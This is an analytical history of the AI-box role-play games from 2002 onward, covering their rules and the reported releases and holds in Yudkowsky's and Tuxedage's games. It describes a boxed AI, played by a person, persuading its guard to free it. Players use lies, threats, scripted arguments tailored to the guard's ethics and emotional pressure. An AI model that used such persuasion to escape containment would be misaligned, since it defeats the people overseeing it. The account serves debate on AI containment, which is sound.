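# The AI-box role-play games: reported wins and losses since 2002

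## How an AI-box game is played and how its result is declared

An AI-box game is a role-play for two people over text chat. One plays an artificial intelligence that its makers keep in a sealed computer, and tries to talk the other into letting it out. The other plays the guard, who can free the AI at any moment by agreeing to, and who wins by refusing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, invented the game in 2002. He played the AI in the first two games and reported winning both, then wrote rules for the game and published them on his website under the name "AI-Box Experiment". Other people have since played by those rules or variants of them.

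The AI player plays the AI, and the Gatekeeper plays its guard. If the Gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to let the AI out, the game ends in a release and the AI player wins. Any other ending is a hold, and the Gatekeeper wins.

### The dispute behind the game

The debate over confining AI began years before the first AI-box game. In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) reported that Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought people could confine superhuman machines, examine their output and use it safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" because of the difference in speed. He argued that if you were locked in your home, with a thin data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you would surely come up with some way out over years of your own time, though he did not say what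 it would be.

By the end of the 1990s, the argument had moved on to the people around the machine. In a mailing-list exchange in December 1998, Billy Brown listed objections to AI containment that he had thought of in 15 minutes. He started with software, where he thought nobody had ever managed perfect containment, even for programs that humans write. He then turned to social engineering, which means attacking a system through its people. Nobody can find out what an AI is like without some contact with it, and once there is contact, Brown wrote, the AI can talk someone into letting it out, bribe them, or give away valuable programs with seeds of itself inside. Brian Atkins replied by describing a company that keeps its AI in a physically secure building, cut off from the internet, with very strict procedures for the staff who deal with it. He found it "a little far-fetched" that the AI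 would still get out.

A year later, in a message of December 1999, Yudkowsky imagined himself guarding an AI on an isolated machine whose only output was a text terminal, "absolutely determined not to let it out". He thought this "might be a fair fight" against a mind four times as smart as he was, though he would eventually lose if he let the AI talk and did not take a sledgehammer to the box. He added that in real life he would let the AI out at once, because he was its friend.

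The game was an attempt to get evidence, which none of this had provided. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced his rules on 6 July with a short dialogue between two unnamed people. The first wants to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with one communications channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The second replies that this might work for a dumber-than-human AI, but a "transhuman" (smarter-than-human) one would just convince them to let it out. The first says there is no chance of that, since a person can always say no. The second then offers to play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours, and to pay the first $10 if they are still saying no at the end.

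The game depends on someone making the very strong claim that no words could ever persuade them to let the AI out. Even one release is a problem for that claim, at least as it applies to the person making it, whereas someone who only thinks persuasion is unlikely can accept a release or two. Hal Finney, who joined the discussion on 8 July, further inferred that a superintelligence "should be far more able to convince people" than Yudkowsky was. A game in which the AI stays in the box is weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion, because one human's failure to persuade tells us little about what a much smarter talker could do. When another list member, Michael Wiik, called the whole thing ridiculous and asked what it could prove, Yudkowsky replied that people kept telling him they could not imagine anything that would convince them, and that the point of the game was "to show that they are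 wrong".

Colin Hales objected that an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box to begin with. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to keep proposing larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, or an AI that learns about the outside world before it goes into the box. He thought all of these designs were moot if humans could not keep the AI in. Hales still called the scenario "nice as a game but flawed as a potential real situation". He argued that an AI that starts life in isolation would either never become useful or would learn the lessons of deprivation and be worth fearing for that reason.

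Yudkowsky now thinks the dispute is outdated. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the companion website to their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares call the idea that AI companies might try boxing "rather quaint", since the companies are busy connecting their systems to the internet. Beyond the risk of persuasion, they argue that an AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and that a person who carries out an AI's plans without fully understanding them is already acting in the world on its behalf.

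### The rules in the order of a game

The players in the first two games agreed in advance only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the other rules afterwards, based on his experience of playing, as a guide for possible future tests. "The standard rules" refers to this text, from July 2002.

Under the standard rules, the two players begin by publicly announcing the game and the handicap, which is the sum the AI player will pay the Gatekeeper if the AI is not released. The handicap was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. A Gatekeeper who releases the AI pays nothing. No other real money may depend on the result.

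In a footnote on the 2025 website, Yudkowsky writes that he bet "someone their $20 against my $0" and that they paid. This does not match his 2002 descriptions of either of that year's games, in which he was the one who stood to pay. The 2002 descriptions are better evidence for those two games because he wrote them within months of playing.

After the announcement, the players meet in a private chat. The Gatekeeper must really converse with the AI player for the agreed minimum time, normally two hours. Yudkowsky's example of a violation is turning away from the screen to listen to classical music. A Gatekeeper could still type a word now and then while reading something else. In 2013 Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, found the standard rules lacking in several ways and wrote a stricter version.

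The AI player cannot lose before the minimum time is up except by conceding. A Gatekeeper therefore cannot end the game early by arranging for the AI's hardware to be destroyed the first time the AI asks to be let out.

The Gatekeeper has to listen for at least two hours, but play can continue into overtime for as long as the Gatekeeper chooses to keep talking. Yudkowsky explained this rule on 8 July 2002, after Finney had marvelled that anyone could change a committed person's mind in two hours. Yudkowsky had actually needed about four hours in the second game. A Gatekeeper in overtime has already done enough to win and could leave with the handicap, so the extra time can only help the AI player.

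Within the fiction, the AI player may say almost anything, including lies, threats, and promises of riches to the Gatekeeper. The rules forbid real-world bribes and intimidation, such as offering to pay the Gatekeeper $100 after the game in return for a release, or sending someone to threaten them.

The Gatekeeper may resist by any means, including good arguments, bad arguments, and flat refusal without reasons. The Gatekeeper may also drop out of character and answer as a player who doesn't intend to lose, as long as the conversation continues until the minimum time has passed.

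The AI player decides most of what is true in the game's invented world. If the Gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer before considering a release, the AI player can say that the AI has supplied one, and this counts as true in the game. If the Gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can skip the story ahead by a week and continue. The AI player also reports the results of any imaginary tests the Gatekeeper runs on the AI. But the Gatekeeper does not have to believe the AI's claims about its own intentions, and no development in the backstory can oblige the Gatekeeper to open the box.

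A release counts only if the Gatekeeper intends it. If the AI player tricks the Gatekeeper into typing "you are out" in answer to an unrelated question, the game continues. It also continues if the Gatekeeper makes a mistake that would free a real AI. A Gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint for a nanotechnology device, or grants a restricted internet connection that any competent program could abuse, would still win as long as they never decided to let the AI go.

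This last rule, that an accidental escape does not count, makes sense if the game is a test of the claim in the dialogue, whose first speaker boasted of a firm will but not of careful engineering. It would be odd in a test of security, since a real AI that got out by accident would still have escaped. Anders Sandberg suggested to the list that one might run the scenario with a gaming group instead. Yudkowsky replied that in that kind of role-play one would probably want to let the AI escape by planting a Trojan horse. He asked anyone who tried it to say clearly that it was role-play when they reported the result.

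The core rules have lasted. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a much later player's account, describes the same two hours of compulsory conversation, ban on real-world incentives, and requirement that any release of the AI be a knowing choice by the Gatekeeper.

### How the result becomes public

The losing player announces the result to the public. This is the Gatekeeper if they let the AI out, and the AI player otherwise. In 2002 players did this by email, and Yudkowsky told Wiik that the AI has not won unless the Gatekeeper sends a message along the lines of "I let the AI out".

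The same arrangement partly deals with cheating. Wiik had asked what would happen if the AI player lied, starting with a false promise to follow the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the Gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks them, so the AI player can get away with a violation only if the Gatekeeper allows it. "If you can get consent, that shows something in itself," he wrote. This reasonably answers the concern for the Gatekeeper, but it does less to help anyone else tell whether a reported release came from persuasion within the rules or from something the Gatekeeper chose to overlook.

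Neither player may reveal anything about the game except its outcome unless both agree, so the log of the conversation usually stays private. On 9 July a list member who wrote as Zero Powers asked to see the first two logs. Yudkowsky refused because he did not want everyone to read the transcript and announce that they would not have fallen for that. As long as people do not know what happened to the Gatekeeper, he argued, they will have a harder time "logicking themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them". According to the rules page, secrecy also spares both players embarrassment, so the AI player can be devious and the Gatekeeper can be pig-headed without worrying how it will look.

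An outsider can check that the loser publicly admitted defeat and that the winner has not contradicted it, but not whether the players kept to the rules, how hard the Gatekeeper tried or what led to the decision. An admission of defeat is stronger evidence than a claim of victory, but two people who wanted to fake a result could do so with a single dishonest email.

Finney questioned how committed the Gatekeepers were, though he did not suspect anyone of faking. They had said they were firmly resolved to keep the AI in, but he wondered what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep it in at all. He proposed a public conversation before the game, in which third parties would question the Gatekeeper and suggest reasons for holding out. Readers could then see how convinced the Gatekeeper was at the start, and a release would impress them more. The game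 itself would stay secret. Yudkowsky called the proposal "a very interesting point" and promised to suggest it the next time he set up a game.

### Which side the rules favour

Yudkowsky never said that the game was fair, and he did not think it needed to be. He told Sandberg that both sides should have a chance of winning in role-playing, but that it would have been "a fair answer to the question" if the AI side had no chance at all in the experiment.

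In theory, the Gatekeeper has a much easier job. The Gatekeeper can win the game and earn the handicap just by refusing, without giving a reason. Tricks and accidents do not count against the Gatekeeper, who also decides what breaks the rules. In return, the AI player is guaranteed a hearing, may lie freely, and controls most of the backstory. These advantages can keep the Gatekeeper listening but cannot force a release, which is why overtime matters so much.

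The AI player has one large advantage that isn't in the rules. A real guard would presumably believe that a mistake could be catastrophic, but a Gatekeeper in a game knows that there is no AI and that giving in costs $10 or $20. Finney was making a similar point when he asked about motivation. The AI player also has a disadvantage, because the dispute was about something smarter than a human and the player is only human. The rules give us no way to tell whether the advantage outweighs the disadvantage.

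Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing as a way to contain a transhuman AI and who said they could not imagine how even such an AI would persuade them. The game was meant to challenge that confidence, and a release by someone who was merely curious would not refute it. But someone who has taken a public position on superintelligent AI may be more stubborn than an ordinary guard, or far more willing to take a clever argument seriously for two hours. Yudkowsky describes the results as anecdotal evidence, and even a long run of games with Gatekeepers chosen this way would not give a release rate that applied to guards in general.

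## Yudkowsky's five games: three releases and two holds

Yudkowsky has reported five games, playing the AI in each. Nathan Russell and David McFadzean released him in March and July 2002. Carl Shulman also released him at some point in the next six years. Two more Gatekeepers, Russell Wallace and a player who went by D. Alex, then kept him in.

In the first two games, in 2002, Yudkowsky had to pay the Gatekeeper a small sum if he failed to get out. In the last three, the Gatekeeper had to pay him, apparently thousands of dollars, if Yudkowsky got out.

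| Gatekeeper | Date | Money | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Russell | March 2002 | Yudkowsky pays $10 on a hold | Two-hour minimum, actual length unknown | Release |
| David McFadzean | July 2002 | Yudkowsky pays $20 on a hold | About four hours | Release |
| Carl Shulman | Between July 2002 and 2008 | Gatekeeper pays on a release, exact sum unknown | Unknown | Release |
| Russell Wallace | After Shulman's game, by 2008 | Gatekeeper pays on a release, exact sum unknown | Unknown | Hold |
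| D. Alex | After Shulman's game, by 2008 | Gatekeeper pays on a release, exact sum unknown | Unknown | Hold |

### Nathan Russell, March 2002

The first game came out of an argument Yudkowsky had already had many times. In his 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he recalls someone proposing to keep an AI isolated in a computer. When he gave his usual reply, that person found it hard to imagine "ANY possible combination of words" that would make them go against something they had strongly resolved to believe.

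This time Yudkowsky suggested trying it. He would pretend to be "a brain in a box" and send the Gatekeeper $10 by PayPal if he was still in the box at the end. The Gatekeeper could resolve to believe whatever he liked, as strongly and as far in advance as he liked. Yudkowsky also required secrecy from the start in case he won, which he called "perhaps unlikely".

Yudkowsky does not name this Gatekeeper in the essay, but his rules page names Nathan Russell as the first Gatekeeper. It is unclear how closely the essay quotes Russell. The capital letters suggest that Yudkowsky copied the remark from an old message, but he wrote the essay six years after the game and introduces the remark as the kind of thing people "usually" say.

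Taken at face value, the remark is weaker than the claim in the dialogue Yudkowsky published that July, where the first speaker sees "no chance" of being persuaded. Arepo (2011) drew the same distinction between the first two Gatekeepers in the forum thread *AI in a box*. Russell thought he was unlikely to let the AI out, while McFadzean did not think it possible.

The players discussed the games publicly on SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superintelligent AI. When Yudkowsky announced the first two games together on 6 July 2002, he linked to seven SL4 messages, four about Russell's game and three about McFadzean's. The article *AI-box experiment* on RationalWiki, a website openly scornful of Yudkowsky, cites one message from each Gatekeeper as evidence for the results. Russell's message, "Re: The 'AI Box' experiment", is dated 8 March 2002, so his game must have finished by then.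 The article quotes neither message, and what the two men said before playing comes from Yudkowsky's later account.

The only figure for the length of Russell's game is the agreed minimum of two hours. When Finney marvelled in July that people had changed their minds in just two hours, Yudkowsky corrected him about McFadzean but did not mention Russell. This suggests that the first game did not run far over two hours, though the omission is weak evidence.

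### David McFadzean, July 2002

The second Gatekeeper was McFadzean. Yudkowsky does not name him in the essay either, but describes him as "a better-known figure in the community". McFadzean told Yudkowsky that he remembered the first Gatekeeper's release of the AI but that it was not proof, and that he was still convinced nothing Yudkowsky could say would make him open the box.

Before accepting, Yudkowsky asked McFadzean whether he believed that a transhuman AI couldn't persuade him. According to Yudkowsky, McFadzean thought seriously about it and answered that he couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say that would get him to let it out. Yudkowsky replied, "Okay, now we have a bet."

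The question mattered because someone can be sure of beating Yudkowsky at a parlour game without having any view about superintelligence. McFadzean's second answer committed him to the position Yudkowsky meant the game to challenge. The arrangement was a handicap like Russell's, with none of McFadzean's own money at risk, although Yudkowsky calls it a $20 bet.

McFadzean released the AI after the required time had passed. Yudkowsky recalled a few days later that the game had taken "around four hours total, I think", so McFadzean kept talking for about two hours longer than he had to. Nobody has explained publicly why he stayed. He may have found the conversation interesting, felt that leaving would be unsporting, or already begun to doubt his position.

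McFadzean reported the outcome of his game to SL4 on 5 July 2002, in a message titled "Re: AI-Box Experiment 2: Yudkowsky and McFadzean". The "Re:" suggests that somebody had already started a thread named after the match. Yudkowsky published his rules the next day.

Those rules did not exist when Russell and McFadzean played. Yudkowsky states on the rules page that he voluntarily kept to the AI player's rules in both games, including the ban on real-world bribes and threats. He makes no such statement about the Gatekeepers, and only says that he wishes he had thought to set out their rules earlier. Arepo noticed the difference and reasoned that it would only have made Yudkowsky's task harder. That seems right, since the Gatekeeper's rules mostly take away ways of avoiding the conversation, such as impossible demands or imaginary committees, which a Gatekeeper in 2002 had not promised to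 give up.

The two results impressed people well beyond the mailing list. Yudkowsky reprints several comments forwarded to him from the Something Awful forums. One poster could not see how anybody would say yes when $10 was at stake, there was no AI at the other end, and the player could type "No" every few minutes and read other web pages. Another concluded that either the tests were faked or Yudkowsky was an evil genius with mind-control powers.

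Yudkowsky had not done much to discourage this. When he refused to release the logs in July 2002, he added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", as if people had a master password like a computer's. But by 2008 he had been persuaded to give a single hint on the technology forum Hacker News, saying that there was "no super-clever special trick" and that he "just did it the hard way". In the essay he adds that he did not bribe the other player or otherwise violate the spirit of the game. These assurances come from the winner and rest on his word alone.

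### Finney's question about commitment

Hal Finney doubted how committed the first two Gatekeepers really were. He wrote that both had *said* they were firmly committed (his emphasis), and he hoped Yudkowsky would repeat the game with a public interview of the Gatekeeper beforehand.

There is little published evidence of commitment. For Russell it is one remark, and for McFadzean it is two remarks and a report that he thought before making the second. Yudkowsky's question to McFadzean amounted to a very short interview by the person who was about to be his opponent. It established what McFadzean believed about persuasion, but not why he wanted the AI to stay in the box or whether he had any reason that could withstand four hours of argument.

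This affects how surprising the releases are. Someone can sincerely believe that no words could move them, based only on confidence in their own stubbornness. If the AI player then gives them a reason to open the box, they have no reason to weigh against it. A Gatekeeper who had spent an evening defending containment in public would at least have such reasons ready.

Yudkowsky had promised to suggest an interview the next time he set up a game, and he copied the proposal onto his rules page as a reader's recommendation, which players are free to ignore. His own suggestions include a digital signature on the Gatekeeper's message, for Gatekeepers who have one. A signature would help show that the message was genuine, but it could not show how hard the Gatekeeper had tried.

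There is no sign of a public interview before any of his three later games. They also seem to have begun without the public announcement his rules recommend.

### The offers of money

According to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky's last three games came about after strangers began offering him thousands of dollars (he gives $5,000 as an example) if he could talk them into a release. He did not think they were sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI would fail to persuade them. They were "just curious" whether he could do it, but the money tempted him. He looked into whether they could afford to lose it, then played against three of them.

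These games broke his 2002 ban on real money beyond the handicap. They also broke his policy of playing only against people who firmly believed in boxing, going by his own description of those making the offers.

Yudkowsky had foreseen a version of the change in the money. His rules page lists an even bet, in place of the one-way handicap, as a possible variant. He describes it as a more severe handicap for the AI player and asks why the AI player would need one. The offers he later accepted involved much larger sums, but he mentions no payment to the Gatekeeper for a hold in these games, and on the terms he describes, a Gatekeeper who held just kept their own money.

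The choice of players weakens both the releases and the holds as evidence. If a Gatekeeper was merely curious, a release does not refute anything they believed. A hold is weak evidence for boxing, because the Gatekeeper may have been betting only that Yudkowsky was not a superintelligence.

One reader made this kind of offer in the comments under the essay. Halfway through reading it, he had decided to put up $2,000 against $100 of Yudkowsky's. He admitted that he did not perfectly qualify, because he thought a real transhuman AI very probably could convince him. He doubted only that Yudkowsky could do it in a "toy situation". He became more doubtful at the end of the essay, where he learned of the two losses. Until then he had heard only of the successes.

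### Carl Shulman's release

Yudkowsky does not name the three later players in his essay, writing only that he won the first of their games and lost the next two. The names come from later discussion among people who followed the games. Shulman, who has worked as a Singularity Institute researcher, has confirmed that Yudkowsky won only his game of the three and that the two losses came after it.

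Shulman said he went in intending to be indifferent to the money and was motivated by interest in seeing the methods. He also said he thought the cash at stake in the last three games was more than 100 times larger than before. The handicaps in 2002 had been $10 and $20, so this would put the later sums above $1,000, which fits Yudkowsky's example of a $5,000 offer. Neither man gives the exact stake, date or length of this game.

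A release under these terms should have cost Shulman a large sum of his own money, while Russell and McFadzean gave up only a small prize, so his decision is more striking in that respect. But resolving beforehand not to care about the money removes much of its effect, and curiosity about the methods is a reason to listen closely. He also was not defending a public position that boxing would work. Finney's question about what the Gatekeeper thought he was protecting applies to this game at least as much as to the first two.

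Shulman confirmed years after the game that he had lost as Gatekeeper. This is still the admission that the standard rules call for after a release, although it is meant to come promptly.

### Russell Wallace's hold

Russell Wallace answered questions about his game in the comments under *Shut up and do the impossible!*, so more is public about his experience than about the other four Gatekeepers'. He said he could not discuss specifics, but he was willing to describe his own attitude.

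Another commenter, David, had suggested that Yudkowsky would lose more often if the loser had to pay thousands of dollars. Wallace replied that he would not have signed up if the money had mattered more to him than "playing out the experiment properly" and finding out what would really happen. He said he was too immersed in the game to think about the money, and that during an earthquake he would probably have paused to work it into the scene before leaving the keyboard.

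Wallace also said that he had treated the question of whether to release the AI as one "to be seriously asked" throughout, but that "at no point was I on the verge of doing it". By his own account, he engaged with the fiction rather than just typing "No" every few minutes. A commenter called anki pressed him for the highest probability of release during the game and when it had occurred, but Wallace declined to invent numbers without statistical data.

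In the same exchange, Wallace said that no possible entity with only ordinary sources of information about him could persuade him over text chat to do arbitrary things. This sounds much like the belief Yudkowsky used to look for in an opponent. Wallace said he did not know what would happen if an AI had an uploaded copy of his mind and an enormous computer on which to run experiments on the copy.

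This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's description of the later players as merely curious. Yudkowsky may have been generalising about the people who made offers, Wallace may have kept quiet about his views before the game, or winning may have made Wallace surer of himself than he was when he agreed to play. An interview of the kind Finney proposed would have settled the question.

Wallace also vouched for the conduct of the game. When a commenter named Silas guessed that Yudkowsky won by convincing Gatekeepers that a release would be good publicity for the dangers of AI, Wallace answered that his game had involved "no cheap tricks" and that both players had followed the spirit as well as the letter of the rules. Silas objected that nobody had defined a cheap trick, so outsiders were being asked to trust an unknown standard.

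Silas had a point. A simpler limit is that Wallace knew only about his own game, which Yudkowsky lost. His testimony is good evidence that Yudkowsky played fairly in that game, but only indirect evidence about the three Yudkowsky won.

A more suspicious commenter, Ron Garret, asked how anyone could know that Wallace was not a persona Yudkowsky had created. Wallace replied, "I didn't let the AI out of the box :-)". This was a reasonable answer, because someone who invented Gatekeepers to make himself look persuasive would have little reason to invent one who beat him, except to make the deception more credible.

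### D. Alex's hold

Least is known about the game against D. Alex. Later lists of the results name D. Alex as the gatekeeper in the remaining hold, which is one of the two losses Yudkowsky admitted to after his one win. The game followed the same general arrangement as those with Shulman and Wallace, in which the gatekeeper would owe Yudkowsky money for releasing the AI. D. Alex has made no known statement about the size of the stake, the length of the conversation, or how close it came to a release.

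We therefore cannot tell whether this hold resembled Wallace's. The game would count as a hold whether D. Alex was as absorbed in it as Wallace was and never tempted, wavered for hours, or decided at the start to give one-word answers until the time ran out.

### Why Yudkowsky stopped

After the second loss Yudkowsky "called a halt to it". He explains in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He calls himself a sore loser. He had made a desperate effort and lost anyway, and he writes that both the losing and the desperation hurt. The experience wrecked him for that day and the day after.

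He gave further reasons in the comments, after readers speculated about whether he could force people to do things. He wrote that he was "once again aghast" at how many of them assumed he had no ethics. Part of his motive for the original games had been to test an ability that he thought he had but could never use in real life. He wanted to know whether he was really giving something up by being ethical or was overestimating himself. The game seemed to let him go all out against another person and still act ethically.

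RationalWiki quotes Yudkowsky giving a less solemn version of the same motive. His reaction to *The Silence of the Lambs*, in which Hannibal Lecter talks a fellow prisoner into killing himself, was "Let's see him do it over a text-only IRC channel" (IRC is an early form of internet chat). He added that he was not a psychopath, just very competitive.

By the time he stopped, Yudkowsky doubted that the arrangement was as ethical as he had thought. Going all out against someone meant practising abilities he didn't think he should practise. He also thought the Gatekeepers probably had not understood what they were agreeing to, so that "there wasn't really informed consent". The worry about consent is natural, because his rules free the AI player from the usual ethical limits on persuasion, and a Gatekeeper who signs up out of curiosity may not expect the other player to use that freedom fully.

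These ethical reasons apply equally to games he won and games he lost, so they do not by themselves explain why he stopped when he did. The essay suggests that losing made him desperate and that he disliked how he behaved when desperate. Two defeats in a row may also have made the game less fun and the objections more persuasive to him. He did not choose the moment to flatter his record, since stopping after Shulman's game would have left him with three releases in three games.

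Shulman thinks Yudkowsky grew overconfident after beating him and accepted the last two challenges for that reason. Yudkowsky himself puts more weight on the money, though the two explanations are compatible.

In a later exchange about playing for large sums, Yudkowsky said that such games were "hard enough already" and that he "was 1 for 3 on those when I called a halt", which agrees with the essay. It also shows that he counts his games by the size of the stakes rather than relying on his overall score of three releases in five. He has not ruled out a return, since he also wrote of someone offering "sufficiently huge stakes" to make him play again. This is a little surprising because he had stopped partly over consent, although he may have mentioned huge stakes just as a way of saying no.

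### The dates of the last three games

The results of the first two games have firm dates, but the other three games can only be placed between 8 July 2002, when Yudkowsky was still describing the next game as a future event, and his 2008 essay, by which time he had played all three and given up. An unsigned web page, *AI-Box Experiment*, dates the offers of up to $5,000 to 2004 to 2005. Those dates are plausible, but the page is a weak source, and there is no better one for a narrower range.

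Part of the difficulty is that people would look for these games on the page that describes the first two, but Yudkowsky writes in the essay that he "never got around to adding" them. As of August 2026 he still had not. On the rules page he states that the test has been run twice so far and gives the results against Russell and McFadzean.

RationalWiki's *AI-box experiment* criticizes this and notes that the rules page has changed in other ways since 2002. That appears to be right, since the page credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with supporting Yudkowsky's work, and the Singularity Institute took that name only in 2013. The credit may be a standard footer for the whole website, so whoever added it may not have reread the list of games. Yudkowsky also disclosed both losses in a widely read essay under his own name, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide them. But a reader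 who starts from the rules page will think he won every time.

Arepo, for example, wrote in 2011 that to his knowledge Yudkowsky had played only twice. Another forum member, DanielLC, had learned from RationalWiki that two Gatekeepers had won, one of them Wallace, but had "never found complete information". A reader commenting on the essay asked for a citation documenting the participants, stakes and results of the three later games.

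The omission affected how people explained the releases. Arepo suspected that Yudkowsky had used a single trick that worked only on people who were unprepared for it, a natural guess given a record of two wins in two attempts. The reader who asked for a citation knew about the losses and thought they counted against a reliable trick. They do count against a trick that works on everybody, but a method could still work on only some Gatekeepers, and five games with secret logs are not enough to show which kind it works on.

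## Tuxedage's games in 2013

In 2013 a member of LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, began playing the game under the name Tuxedage. He probably played seven games that year, six as the AI and one as the Gatekeeper. He was released in three of his six games as the AI, and the AI player gave up in the game where he was the Gatekeeper. The total is uncertain because he summed up his record as "3 Wins, 3 Losses" without listing the games, and it is not obvious which six he meant.

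The logs are private, as in Yudkowsky's games. But for three of the seven games, Tuxedage published both players' accounts and the Gatekeeper's forecast of the result. For two of those three, he also gave his own forecast.

| Opponent | Tuxedage's role | Rules | Money | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNuts | AI player | Apparently standard | None known | About six hours, by a later account | Hold |
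| Fjoelsvider | Gatekeeper | Standard | None known | 1 hour 20 minutes | Hold (AI player conceded) |
| SoundLogic | AI player | Tuxedage | Gatekeeper pays $20 to play and $40 more on a release | Unknown | Release |
| Alexei | AI player | Tuxedage, but the Gatekeeper controls the backstory | Gatekeeper pays $300 to play, apparently $750 in all on a release | 2.5 hours | Hold |
| Anonymous | AI player | Tuxedage | Same as for Alexei | 5 hours | Hold |
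| DEA7TH | AI player (probably Tuxedage) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Release |
| Another anonymous player | AI player | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Release |

### MixedNuts, January

Tuxedage played the AI in his first game and lost. He published his report on 21 January 2013. The Gatekeeper was MixedNuts, also known as Leotal. Tuxedage identified him months later, when he asked "the Gatekeeper from my last game, Leotal/MixedNuts" to check another log. He must have meant the January game, because he had played only one other game in between, and he was the Gatekeeper in that one.

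MixedNuts publicly agreed with Tuxedage's report. He said he had been entirely wrong to approach the game as a battle of wits for bragging rights, a description that suggests no money was involved. Tuxedage had found a weakness that MixedNuts knew about but had never expected to matter. MixedNuts called the game emotionally wrecking, though probably worse for Tuxedage. He did not expect to be a Gatekeeper again soon, but he later played and won a second game in that role.

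The only figure for the game's length, six hours, is second-hand. It comes from SoundLogic, a later opponent, who wondered how MixedNuts (Leotal) had lasted that long. If he was right, MixedNuts stayed about four hours longer than the two hours the standard rules require and still kept the AI in. McFadzean had released Yudkowsky after about four hours in total.

Losing put Tuxedage in what he called "incredibly frustrating weird mental states", and he declared that he would never play again. He was also convinced that winning as the AI was "ridiculously easy", though he later wrote that it would be quite bad to claim this without a victory to back it up.

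### Fjoelsvider, who conceded

About seven months later, Tuxedage played two more games. He was the Gatekeeper in the first, against Fjoelsvider, a regular in the LessWrong chat channel. Fjoelsvider thought an AI could easily escape and wanted to test this. They used the standard rules, and Tuxedage did not prepare.

Halfway through, Tuxedage wondered whether he could do more than wait for the time to run out, and tried to persuade the AI to stay in its box. Fjoelsvider, who played the AI, agreed to stay, which amounted to conceding. The game lasted 1 hour and 20 minutes of a possible two hours and ran to 7,066 words. It is the only one of Tuxedage's games that ended in a concession.

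Fjoelsvider had no account on the LessWrong website, and Tuxedage published no statement or forecast from him, so the only evidence for the result is Tuxedage's own report. This mainly affects Tuxedage's record, because he counted the game as a win. It has little bearing on the argument about boxing, since most people would expect the AI to stay in the box when its player gives up after 80 minutes.

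Tuxedage quotes a chat in which he asked whether he could convince the AI to remain in the box, and someone whose name he removed answered "Do it!" If that person was a bystander, Tuxedage was chatting with other people while he guarded the AI, which he banned in the next game.

### What the Tuxedage rules changed

After playing twice, Tuxedage decided that the standard rules were too lenient on the Gatekeeper. In his view, they allowed the Gatekeeper to type "k" after everything the AI player wrote, without reading it. They also allowed the Gatekeeper to look at Facebook or talk to other people during the game. His own version requires the Gatekeeper to read and consider what the AI player writes, reply to it, and do nothing else at the same time.

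Tuxedage defended the duty to reply by saying that typing "k" was against the spirit of the experiment. He banned multitasking because he had found that it broke immersion, but immersion mostly helps the AI player. By his own account, he beat SoundLogic with a fast stream of prepared arguments while trying to keep him from considering them carefully. The duty to reply was meant to make the Gatekeeper think about the arguments, but it also helped Tuxedage rush SoundLogic through them. One LessWrong reader sensibly suggested that a Gatekeeper who honestly needs a long time to understand an argument should be free to take it.

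Someone asked both players whether Tuxedage could have won under the standard rules. SoundLogic thought Tuxedage's changes to the rules were "just patches to fix a few holes" and made no real difference. Tuxedage thought he could have won this game anyway, because SoundLogic was curious enough to keep listening. He thought the standard rules would very slightly lower his chances against other people. He said he had designed his version to be marginally better for the AI player, by removing the worst things a Gatekeeper could do.

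Other readers disagreed about whether this was fair. One thought a gatekeeping procedure should not make things easier for the AI. Another answered that nobody would build an AI, put it in a box and then ignore it. A third wanted a compromise in which the Gatekeeper had to read everything but could answer with silence or "I don't want to talk about it".

A later exchange between players indicates that the Tuxedage rules also give the AI player the win if the Gatekeeper leaves before the minimum time is up. One player objected that such a win would only show that unpleasantness can drive people out of a conversation. That seems right, and this report would not count it as a release. SoundLogic, however, stayed and gave in.

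### SoundLogic's release

SoundLogic was a stranger to Tuxedage and an experienced Gatekeeper who had won every game. He offered $20 to play and another $40 if he released the AI. He wanted to play because he could not imagine what kind of argument might persuade him, which he called "a glaring hole in my knowledge".

When Tuxedage asked how likely he was to win, SoundLogic said 1%, or 10% after hearing stories about Tuxedage's earlier games. Tuxedage gave no estimate of his own but wrote that he had believed he would win.

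To prepare, Tuxedage looked into SoundLogic's ethical views and opinions about AI, partly through other people. He wrote a script of 30 to 40 possible approaches, though he expected to have time for seven or eight at most. When a reader asked how much of the script was tailored to SoundLogic, he answered only "High".

Tuxedage was so nervous during the game that he had trouble typing. About halfway through, he dropped an approach that was working and improvised another, which broke the immersion he had built up. SoundLogic told him afterwards that he had been close to giving in at that point. SoundLogic still released the AI later in the game, before Tuxedage had used the method he was saving for last. When Tuxedage described this method to him afterwards, SoundLogic said it would have worked if done right, but would have left him seriously upset for a long time. Tuxedage spent nearly as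 long talking the game over with SoundLogic and making sure he was all right as he had spent playing.

There is better evidence for this release than for most. SoundLogic, who lost, described the game himself. MixedNuts read the log and confirmed the result, that the players had followed the rules, and that nothing in the game went against the spirit of the experiment. Tuxedage called MixedNuts only "sorta independent", and he did come from the same small group of players. The money went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, so that nobody could suspect Tuxedage of handing it back.

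SoundLogic's unbeaten record is less impressive than it sounds. Alexei, who researched earlier games before playing Tuxedage, thought the other AI players he knew of had played poorly or not tried very hard. If SoundLogic had faced opponents like that, we could infer little from his wins about how he would do against someone with a script.

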